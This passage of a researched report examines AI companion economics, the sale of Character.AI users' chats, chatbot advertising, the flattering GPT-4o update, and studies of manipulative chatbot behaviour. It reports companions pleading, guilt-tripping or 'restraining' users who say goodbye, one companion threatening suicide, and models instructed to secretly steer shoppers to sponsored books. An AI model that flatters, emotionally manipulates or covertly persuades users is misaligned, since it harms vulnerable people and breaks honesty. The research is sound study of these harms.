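| Monthly amount | Subscribers at $9.99 | Share of 20 million users | Share of 12 million users |
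|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in 2025: $10 million | 1,000,000 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| Compute in January–August 2026: $7 million | 700,000 | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| All operating costs in August 2026: about $13.8 million | 1,380,000 | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Actual subscription revenue in August 2026: $2.8 million | 280,000 | 1.4% | 2.3% |

The calculation also assumes that every subscriber paid the full price and that the company received all of it. App stores usually keep 15% to 30% of a subscription bought on a phone, and annual plans tend to cost less per month, so the company would have needed more subscribers than the table shows. But the table also leaves out advertising income, which by August covered almost a fifth of operating costs.

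Other companion makers seem to have earned more per user than Character.AI. Sacra estimates that Replika earned $24–30 million with roughly 2 million monthly users. *Meta's Distribution Advantage Over Character.AI*, also from Sacra, puts Character.AI's revenue in July 2025 at a rate of $30 million a year from 20 million monthly users. If the Replika figure is also annual, Replika's revenue was $12–15 per user, compared with $1.50 for Character.AI. Chai, another companion app, reached about $40 million a year with over 10 million users, partly by running smaller models that cost less.

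These are outside estimates from different dates, and none shows a profit. But they suggest that Character.AI's losses came partly from giving a huge audience free access to a product that is expensive to provide. A maker that charges earlier, and for the relationship itself, can earn far more per user with a much smaller audience.

### The sale of users' conversations

Character.AI's bankruptcy also put its users' conversations up for sale. On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, to make the opening bid for the app, $10 million in cash.

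*Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assets on offer included the models, the brand, users' chats, advertising and analytics data, and the accounts through which the company earned money from other firms' ads. A buyer would therefore get both what users had confided and the means to advertise to them.

According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Character.AI's sale of user chats covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In some of the chats, users described self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts to "therapist" and "physician" characters. The sale also included users' IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to people it flagged.

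In October, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of 39 US states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.AI and its data. The draft contract that the company filed in November included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

Later that month a coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data. They pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy had promised "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". They also said the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

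Character.AI first asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, then named it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quotes North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the court also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, but not to the app or the chats. Neither sale is final, and a judge is due to consider both on 7 and 8 December.

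Character.AI disputes that it is selling data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer will keep running the platform and that user information will transfer with it so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. It added that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer.

If the chats did not transfer to the buyer, adult users' companions would have no record of their past conversations. A strict privacy rule could therefore end the relationships of the people it protects, unless the buyer had to ask each user what they wanted.

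But the promise about minors may not cover every chat a minor wrote. A child who registered with a false age has an adult account, and a 19-year-old's account may hold chats from when they were 15. The states' objection explicitly covers chats that users created as minors. Character.AI also said little about what the buyer may do with adults' conversations, beyond a general commitment to high safety and privacy standards.

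Even if the whole winning bid of $32 million was for the data, and none of it for the app, the brand or the models, it would come to about $1.50 per American account. That is much less than one might expect for a record of someone's fears and desires, though the legal dispute may have lowered the price.

A low price lets a buyer without much money acquire both the companion and the record of what people confided in it, so the data can still be harmful. A user who accepted Character.AI's privacy policy years ago had no say in who would later hold their conversations.

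### Advertising in ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude

Most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose assistants, so ads there could reach more of them than ads in dedicated companion apps. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT writes its reply without regard to advertisers, and a separate process selects the ads. This process compares submitted ads with the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, with past chats and earlier responses to ads. If it finds a suitable match, the ad appears below the reply with a label. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, and do not see the conversations.

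Someone who asks for a pasta recipe would thus get the same one whether or not a food company had paid for an ad beneath it. OpenAI also said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

This separation addresses the most obvious danger, that a trusted adviser recommends whatever its maker has been paid to recommend. It doesn't stop OpenAI from using what a person has confided to decide which ad they see, and the label doesn't show which earlier conversation led to the ad.

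OpenAI's rule on sensitive subjects depends on software to recognise them. A lonely user who chats to ChatGPT about dinner every evening might see an ad for a meal-delivery service. The ad would technically comply with the rule, because the user never mentioned their mental health.

When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT, it said that it does not optimise the product for time spent. That promise matters more once ChatGPT carries ads, because longer conversations then bring in more money. Outsiders can't easily check it, because they would need to know which measures OpenAI's staff use to choose between versions of a model.

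In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about some subjects, including religion, health, politics and sexual orientation, for ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

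An ad that appears on Instagram the next day is harder to connect with a conversation than one shown under the chatbot's reply. This makes Meta's approach closer to hidden influence, even though the company announced it publicly. Meta also has less need than Character.AI to make its chatbots pay for themselves. As Sacra points out, Meta can use AI characters to keep people on its services and support a much larger advertising business. Conversations too expensive for a start-up may be worth paying for if they improve Meta's ads elsewhere.

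Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and paid product placements in replies. Its main argument was that depending on ads gives a company a reason to have its assistant look for something to sell. If a user mentions sleeping badly, for example, an assistant without ads can simply explore the causes. Anthropic added that even ads kept apart from the replies would encourage a company to maximise how long people use the assistant and how often they return.

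The promise removes one motive, but Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it still gains when people feel unable to do without Claude. The company also did not rule out changing its mind, and said it would explain its reasons if it did.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

Advertising cannot explain the best-documented case of a chatbot becoming too eager to please, because ChatGPT had no ads at the time. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained of flattery.

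OpenAI first explained ChatGPT's flattery on 29 April, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it attributed the flattery to a new reward based on users' ratings, combined with other training changes.

According to OpenAI's second account, the update did well in automated evaluations. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, and the people who had the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It launched the update based on the positive evaluation and A/B test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

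In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported that people were more likely to return each day to the new version of ChatGPT. If staff compare several versions and release the one people return to most often, they will select for flattery whenever it brings people back. This would also happen at a company that earned all its revenue from subscriptions.

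OpenAI wrote its accounts after public criticism, so it had reason to present the episode as an honest mistake. It still admitted that people inside the company had noticed something wrong before release. One can conclude that OpenAI gave usage figures more weight than its testers' unease, but not that anyone set out to make users dependent.

The usage figures also cannot show whether the update was good for people. Someone who returns each day because ChatGPT helps them with a difficult job looks the same in the data as someone who returns because it keeps flattering them.

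### Why manipulation may not pay

Makers also have commercial reasons to avoid manipulative design. One is that its appeal can wear off, as the appeal of relationship-seeking behavior did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Suppose a needier companion keeps people chatting 20% longer in its first week but leads more of them to cancel in the third month. A company that measured only the first week would choose the needier design, which would harm users and lose the company money over the year.

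Users may also resent being manipulated. OpenAI reversed its update within days because people publicly complained about it. Making users feel guilty when they say goodbye can prolong a conversation, but De Freitas and colleagues found that it can also make them more inclined to leave the app for good. Resentment protects users only from tactics they notice. Flattery is harder to resent than a guilt trip, and many people enjoyed the update OpenAI withdrew.

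Legal costs are the most serious deterrent, and Character.AI's history shows both their strength and their limits. Families sued the company over the deaths of young users, and regulators in many states investigated it. The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s, although young people made up much of its audience. The legal trouble also put off investors, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for its bankruptcy.

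The lawsuits probably hastened Character.AI's failure more than they caused it. Compute alone cost more than the company's total revenue in every period for which figures are available. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. A harmless companion with the same costs and revenue would also have run out of money, so the bankruptcy is not proof that the market punishes harmful ones.

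Bankruptcy may even weaken the legal deterrent for the platform's next owner. Character.AI is asking the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the buyer could acquire millions of attached users without most of the legal liabilities that arose from how the company treated them. The attorneys general want the platform to be sold only with the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require, so the buyer would bear at least some of the cost of running it safely.

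## Audits of how companion apps and chatbots treat their users

Researchers use audits to find out whether a chatbot encourages users to grow attached to it. Financial records show what a company gains from that attachment, but not how its chatbot behaves. In an audit, researchers collect the chatbot's replies from real conversations, or provoke replies with prepared messages, and then code them (sort them into categories). To learn how the chatbot's behaviour affects people, they need an experiment or a study that follows users.

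### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in over half of some of the longest. An app therefore often gets a clear signal that someone is about to leave, especially from its most engaged users.

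The researchers audited six apps from the Google Play store: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a farewell picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers coded the replies independently.

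PolyBuzz's characters used an emotionally manipulative tactic in 59% of replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5% and Chai's in 13.5%. Flourish never used one. The study's main figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) covers only the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match these counts.

The table lists the six tactics, with results from two later experiments. Some replies used more than one tactic.

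| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Audit: replies per 1,000 farewells | Experiment: messages sent afterwards | Experiment: intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 74 | 1.46 | 60 |
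| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 58 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 50 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on with the previous subject | 12 | Not tested | Not tested |

The most common tactic, a remark such as "You're leaving already?", is also the mildest. A dinner host might say the same, and few guests would call it manipulation. Pleas of need and attempts to restrain the user are harder to excuse. They appeared in at most 129 of the 1,000 replies, or about one in eight, which is still a lot for a companion that has exchanged four messages with someone.

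### What happens when people get such a reply

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

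After a neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages, so at least 77% of them sent none. After the hook about "one more thing", they sent an average of 3.60. The difference, 3.37 messages, is between 14 and 15 times 0.23, which is the source of the widely repeated claim that engagement rose 14-fold. That figure applies to the most effective tactic and counts only messages sent after the goodbye, of which there are almost none in an ordinary conversation, so it doesn't mean that people used the app 14 times as much. They stayed for 98 seconds after the hook, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye.

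Part of this effect is almost automatic, because people who hear that there is one more thing usually ask what it is. The researchers read 50 conversations per tactic in which people had written back, and everyone who had received the hook showed curiosity. Across all the tactics, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. For example, one person whom the chatbot had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

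Participants also rated how they felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity statistically accounted for some of the extra engagement after the hook. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after every tactic, but not for extra time, probably because people wrote a quick objection and left. Enjoyment and guilt accounted for none of the extra engagement. These links to feelings are weaker evidence than the rise in messages, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings.

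A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the role of curiosity. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The hook also worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, which suggests that the most effective tactic doesn't depend on attachment. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but an experiment with people new to the companion can't test that.

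In a third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using it. They found all five tactics more manipulative than a neutral reply. Restraint, pleas of need and pressure to respond made them more inclined to quit, but the hook and the mild "leaving already?" had no detectable effect. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation of the hook's kind, but the experiment suggests that people noticed it and didn't mind enough to leave. Either way, the risk of losing users gives a company little reason to drop the hook, which is the tactic that works best. However, the participants only imagined using the app, and someone who met the same hook every night might lose patience with it.

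### Other apps and real conversations

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in apps that the goodbye study had not covered. The audit examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. A researcher followed a script through each app, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and others annotated the recordings. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" and Replika asked why. These were single messages, so they show that such replies occur but not how often.

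Rauh and colleagues focused more on the apps themselves than on the conversations. They counted 276 dark patterns, meaning design choices that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. Paradot told the user that it was forming memories of them, then showed a sales pitch when the user tried to view those memories. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat. Replika put the companion's avatar in the background of its subscription screens. It also showed entries from the companion's "diary", some of which seemed meant to prompt personal disclosures.

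The counts are a poor way to rank the apps, because an app with more screens has more places for a dark pattern. They also give a small "X" button the same weight as a misleading claim about what a subscription includes. But the audit shows that several apps used the simulated relationship to sell things.

In both audits, researchers or software stood in for users, and the relationships were only minutes or days old. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. One man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman visiting her boyfriend's city got notifications from her Character.AI companion asking why she was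 with a person instead of with it. Another woman's Character.AI companion threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it.

These examples show that real users encounter the behaviour and that it can continue well into a relationship. They don't establish how common it is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and contacted people who had posted about their companions. These people may have had unusually intense experiences.

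*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that in logs of real conversations, after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, but people who were going to talk for a long time anyway may also be more likely to turn romantic.

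### Bonding and boundaries in general-purpose models

General-purpose assistants can also encourage a bond, even without a companion's persona. Kirk and colleagues sent the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

By 2025 the typical model was still only mildly relationship-seeking. It scored the same as the Llama model from the accompanying trial did when researchers had adjusted that model about a quarter of the way from its normal behaviour to its warmest setting. The grader could have created a false trend by mistaking the chattier style of newer models for warmth, though not by overrating every model equally. The human check on relationship-seeking covered the adjusted Llama models, not these 100.

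Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built the INTIMA benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, to compare how chatbots encourage bonding and set boundaries. From 53 Reddit posts about companionship with AI, they drew up a list of user behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three AI models write 368 messages expressing them. Another model, Qwen-3, graded the chatbots' replies to these messages. Bonding included flattery, claims to human-like qualities, attempts to prolong the conversation and encouragement to withdraw from others. Boundary-setting included referring the user to other people and refusing to play a human role.

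All four models tested showed more bonding than boundary-setting, Google's Gemma-3 the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. When a user said that only the chatbot truly understood them, Gemma replied that this brightened its day "in a manner of speaking". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 said it was glad to help but also encouraged the user to look after their human relationships. The rarest kind of bonding was encouraging users to withdraw from other people.

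Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models' boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. Claude's results fit this: it resisted romance more than any other model but set few boundaries when users described anxiety or loneliness. OpenAI's o3-mini did better on those messages. The benchmark also penalises some responses that are hard to fault, since a person who has just described a panic attack may need comfort before a reminder that they are talking to software.

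INTIMA's other weakness is that each test is a single message, while companionship builds up over many. It therefore can't measure how earlier disclosures affect later replies. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to vary earlier disclosures while keeping the depth of the latest one the same. The replies differed, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of things. After a period of deep disclosure, most of the differences were smaller but still detectable four turns after the user returned to small talk.

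Longer tests have their own problems, and Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) were unusually open in measuring them in *CoMPASS*. They tested eight models that consumers could use free in April 2026, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including a recently widowed 58-year-old man, and each user began with ordinary requests. In some conversations the user stayed businesslike, while in others, over as many as 12 turns, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a substitute for other people. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, then scored every reply from 0 (setting a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the bond).

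According to the first judge, six of the eight models encouraged the bond significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways at once. But the two judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 comparisons the researchers had planned in advance, even though the judges' overall scores across the 800 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean they ranked the conversations identically.

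The two results are compatible because the judges used the low end of the scale differently. Suppose one judge gives a plain answer about homework a 0 and the other gives it a 1, which the scale defines as neutral. If the user then declares affection, the chatbot gently deflects it, and both judges give those replies an average of 0.5, the first judge's scores have risen while the second's have fallen. The judges' high overall agreement came largely from the big differences between models, which both detected. Within a single model, the correlation between their scores averaged only 0.47.

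Both judges ranked the eight models in the same order, and models from the same company scored much more alike than models from different companies. These patterns are better evidence than the size of any one effect, and they suggest that a company's training choices matter more than model size. The judges' agreement on the order also means that results from a single AI grader, as in INTIMA and the 100-model scoring, are safer for ranking models than for judging how much bonding is too much.

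### Replies to people in distress

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, audited about 47,000 turns of conversation between chatbots and real people. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated some of the transcripts, and the rest came from a study in which 110 other people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. An AI model sorted users' messages by type of vulnerability, such as distress or a request for help, and sorted the chatbots' replies into seven kinds. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

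When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. It was 25 percentage points more likely to do so than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its transcripts came from 112 different characters. These differences are partly due to the settings, because people chose which Replika and Character.AI chats to share, and the GPT-4.1 chatbot had only minimal instructions, unlike a commercial product.

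The probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question when a user expressed inner distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points from the first week to the fourth. It more often set limits and referred people elsewhere. The mix of vulnerable and ordinary messages stayed about the same, so it doesn't explain the drift, although what people said within each category may have changed. The AI used to label the replies missed about two-thirds of those that human coders classed as pushback, boundaries or referrals, so these were more common than the estimates suggest.

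Chu and colleagues regard the loss of follow-up questions as a failure, because questions can help people work through distress instead of dwelling on it. Other audits criticise similar behaviour. INTIMA treats follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs as an attempt to prolong the conversation, and Chen and Hiniker call it "endless coaxing" when companions end every turn with a question. A question can both help the person and prolong the conversation, and coding a single reply rarely shows which it is doing. It would help to know whether the chatbot still asks questions after the person says they feel better or want to stop.

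*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) measured how many refusals it took before each of 17 chatbots stopped recommending outside help. Researchers held 150 conversations with each chatbot, beginning each one with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts and refusing help whenever the chatbot recommended it. Some companies' flagship models were among the quickest to stop, while others were among the most persistent. All four Claude models and the DeepSeek models were among the quickest to stop. In OpenAI's model lines, persistence changed considerably between older and newer versions.

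A finding about "ChatGPT" or "Claude" may no longer hold after the company releases a new version. The goodbye study's experiments date from May and June 2025, and its audit was done earlier. Since then, Character.AI has restricted open-ended chat for minors. The audit's 26.5% figure for Character.AI describes the app in the first half of 2025, and only a repeat audit could show whether it is still accurate.

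### Designed or learned

A companion chatbot may give clingy replies even if nobody at the company intended it to. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but they base this on what the companions said. The company may have instructed the model to plead with users to stay, or trained it on ratings or usage figures that favoured such replies. The model may also have picked up the pattern from novels and chat logs in its training data, where people who are fond of each other put off saying goodbye.

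On some apps, users write the characters. The Character.AI companion that threatened suicide was a user's version of a book character with a mental illness. The goodbye study tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so some of the clinginess it recorded may have come from the people who wrote them. The companies still decide which characters to promote and what they may say.

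INTIMA found bonding behaviour in four general-purpose models with no companion persona, which gives some support to the idea that models learn it without anyone asking for it. Kaffee and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. However, they didn't test the same models before that training, so the behaviour could have come from an earlier stage.

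Flourish shows that a company can avoid the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the other companies chose it. Flourish's maker is a public benefit corporation, which must legally consider the public good as well as profit, and the app differs from PolyBuzz in purpose and audience as well as in how it handles goodbyes. A better test would compare one model's farewells with and without a company's instructions. Outside auditors usually can't do this because companies keep those instructions private.

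An app's features are much stronger evidence of the company's intent than its chatbot's messages are. A model can learn to say "please don't go" from its training, but someone at Replika had to decide to put the companion's avatar on the subscription screen.

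## Experiments on what people buy

Companion apps use the simulated relationship to sell things, but audits can't show whether people buy more because of it. Testing this requires an experiment in which people choose between products. The best experiments so far tested general-purpose models as shopping assistants, which participants used for a few minutes and had no relationship with.

### One book in five

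In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a Kindle book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed and secretly marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore on average as good and as cheap as the others, and someone choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

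One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups chatted with one of five models, which fetched five books at a time. Three of the models were American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). In one chat group, the sponsored book came first but the model described all five books neutrally. In the other three, the model was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.

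| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book, per 1,000 shoppers | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 224 | 2.9% | −1.2 points (may be chance) |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 268 | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 612 | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 555 | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
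| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 407 | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Of 1,000 shoppers choosing at random, 200 would pick a sponsored book. With a model trying to persuade them, 612 picked one, so the model in effect persuaded 412 of the other 800, or just over half.

The instruction to persuade changed people's choices, while search placement and the switch to a chatbot made little difference. Salvi and colleagues stress that persuasion nearly tripled the rate seen under search, from 22.4% to 61.2%, but 22.4% is not reliably above the 20% expected by chance. Replacing search with a chatbot without that instruction added 44 shoppers per 1,000, which could also be chance.

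*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft both say sponsored content should stay separate from their chatbots' answers. If they keep to that, their ads are closer to the neutral placement in this experiment than to the persuasion. The 61.2% figure would apply if a company dropped the separation.

The five models persuaded people about equally well. However, each group had only about 80 people per model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the models.

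### What shoppers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and those who had were asked which books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who said they noticed nothing scores zero.

Under open persuasion, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives a score of 17.9%. People who reported bias were usually right about which books the model was promoting, but more than three-quarters of people reported none. When the model had instructions to hide its intent, only 14.6% reported bias and the score fell to 9.5%.

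Hiding the persuasion also made it weaker. The models stopped using some of their more conspicuous tactics, and 40.7% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% when the persuasion wasn't hidden. A company that secretly steered customers would therefore lose some sales, but it would still make far more than with neutral placement.

The 35.1% score in the labelled group is surprisingly low, because these people had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and had seen labels on them throughout. Two-thirds of the group are unlikely to have missed both. Some probably saw the labels but did not think of open advertising as bias, so they answered "no" and scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

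### What labels change

The researchers had predicted that labels would weaken the persuasion. They found a drop of 57 shoppers per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that labels have no effect, because the published margins of error allow for a true drop of anywhere from zero to about 125 per 1,000. The comparison is also less reliable because the two groups came from separate studies, with the unlabelled group recruited in January 2026 and the labelled group in February.

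Even a drop of 125 would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than neutral placement. One likely reason is that a "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't explain why the other four sound dull. The models praised sponsored books, but they also talked down the others by adding caveats or giving them only a flat line or two. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models talked down the others more, and this link was stronger than for any kind of praise. It is only a correlation, though, because the models chose their own tactics.

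The only form of praise clearly linked to sales was personalisation, where the model explained why a book suited the particular reader. The models had only a few minutes of conversation to work with, while a companion could use what a person had confided over months. Nobody has tested whether that would make its recommendations more effective.

Ad labels may affect people's opinion of the chatbot more than their choices. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation and mentioned a relevant product in its answers. They told 179 people that their task was to assess a chatbot's personality, then gave them a version with no ads, with hidden ads, or with ads and a small "Sponsored" link below the reply.

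People rated answers with hidden ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Most noticed that the chatbot mentioned brands, but fewer recognized this as advertising. One participant, who had asked for help with a story, thought the chatbot mentioned Marvel because it was relevant. People who were shown the link trusted the chatbot less, although about half of them said they hadn't noticed it. Almost nobody clicked on it, and more people asked the chatbot itself to stop the ads.

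Each version had only about 60 users, split between GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, and nobody bought anything. The study is therefore better evidence that people overlook ads in answers than that those ads lead to purchases. Its link was also much less prominent than the warning and labels in the e-book experiment, so it provides little evidence about what a good label could do.

### A book or a dollar

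Choosing a book in an experiment costs nothing, so people might go along with a chatbot without wanting what it recommends. To test for this, Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1 in cash. If people in the persuasion groups had agreed only out of politeness, they should have taken the money more often than other participants.

Between 30% and 39% of people in each group kept their book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people.

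But in every group, most people preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. The researchers chose $1 after a pilot in which almost everyone took $2 over a book. So the chatbot influenced a choice that most participants cared little about. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, people steered from one book to another usually got one about as good, and therefore had no particular reason to give it up.

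The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same swap again. The share of people keeping their book hardly changed among those who had used search, but it fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. If 350 of 1,000 shoppers in those groups had kept their book the first time, about 50 of them, or one in seven, would now take the dollar instead.

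That average may understate the reaction of people who had been steered. If people chose sponsored books at the rate found under open persuasion, about 214 of the 350 would have had one. If everyone who changed their mind was in that group, nearly a quarter of those 214 gave the book up once they knew. The labelled group reacted just as much, even though its members already knew that some books were sponsored. They may have minded learning that the experiment was about manipulation more than they minded the sponsorship.

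### The price of the advice, and ordinary salespeople

The sponsored books cost no more than the others, so the e-book experiment can't show whether steering costs people money. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal tested this by giving 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items.

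People who used a chatbot spent more, even when it had no instructions to sell. Those who used the steering version spent over €1 more on average, about 7% of the budget, on items whose Amazon ratings were no better. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, since a T-shirt that lasts twice as long as another may get the same rating. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the chatbots showing more established brands, which tend to charge more, while Amazon's search shows more best-sellers.

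The chatbot users also reported less trust than the people who used search, and found the task harder. This complicates the theory that companions would influence purchases through trust, because a chatbot can raise spending without trust by changing which products people consider.

An obvious objection is that salespeople and advertisers have always steered customers, often towards more expensive products. A fair test would compare the chatbot with a good bookseller on commission, and neither experiment did. General research on persuasion suggests that the bookseller might do just as well. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 121 randomised trials and found AI about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. A later meta-analysis of eight studies found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between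 language models and people.

These experiments don't show that chatbots are unusually persuasive. But no shop could afford to have a skilled salesperson spend ten minutes on every sale of a $7 book, while a chatbot can do it for everyone at once. Customers also know whom a bookseller works for and can be wary of the advice, whereas most people in the e-book experiment never suspected that the chatbot's advice might be biased.

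### How readily models promote a sponsor

In the e-book experiment, the models had clear instructions to sell. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the company only suggests promoting a product. The researchers set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants for simulated customers and suggested that they give priority to certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

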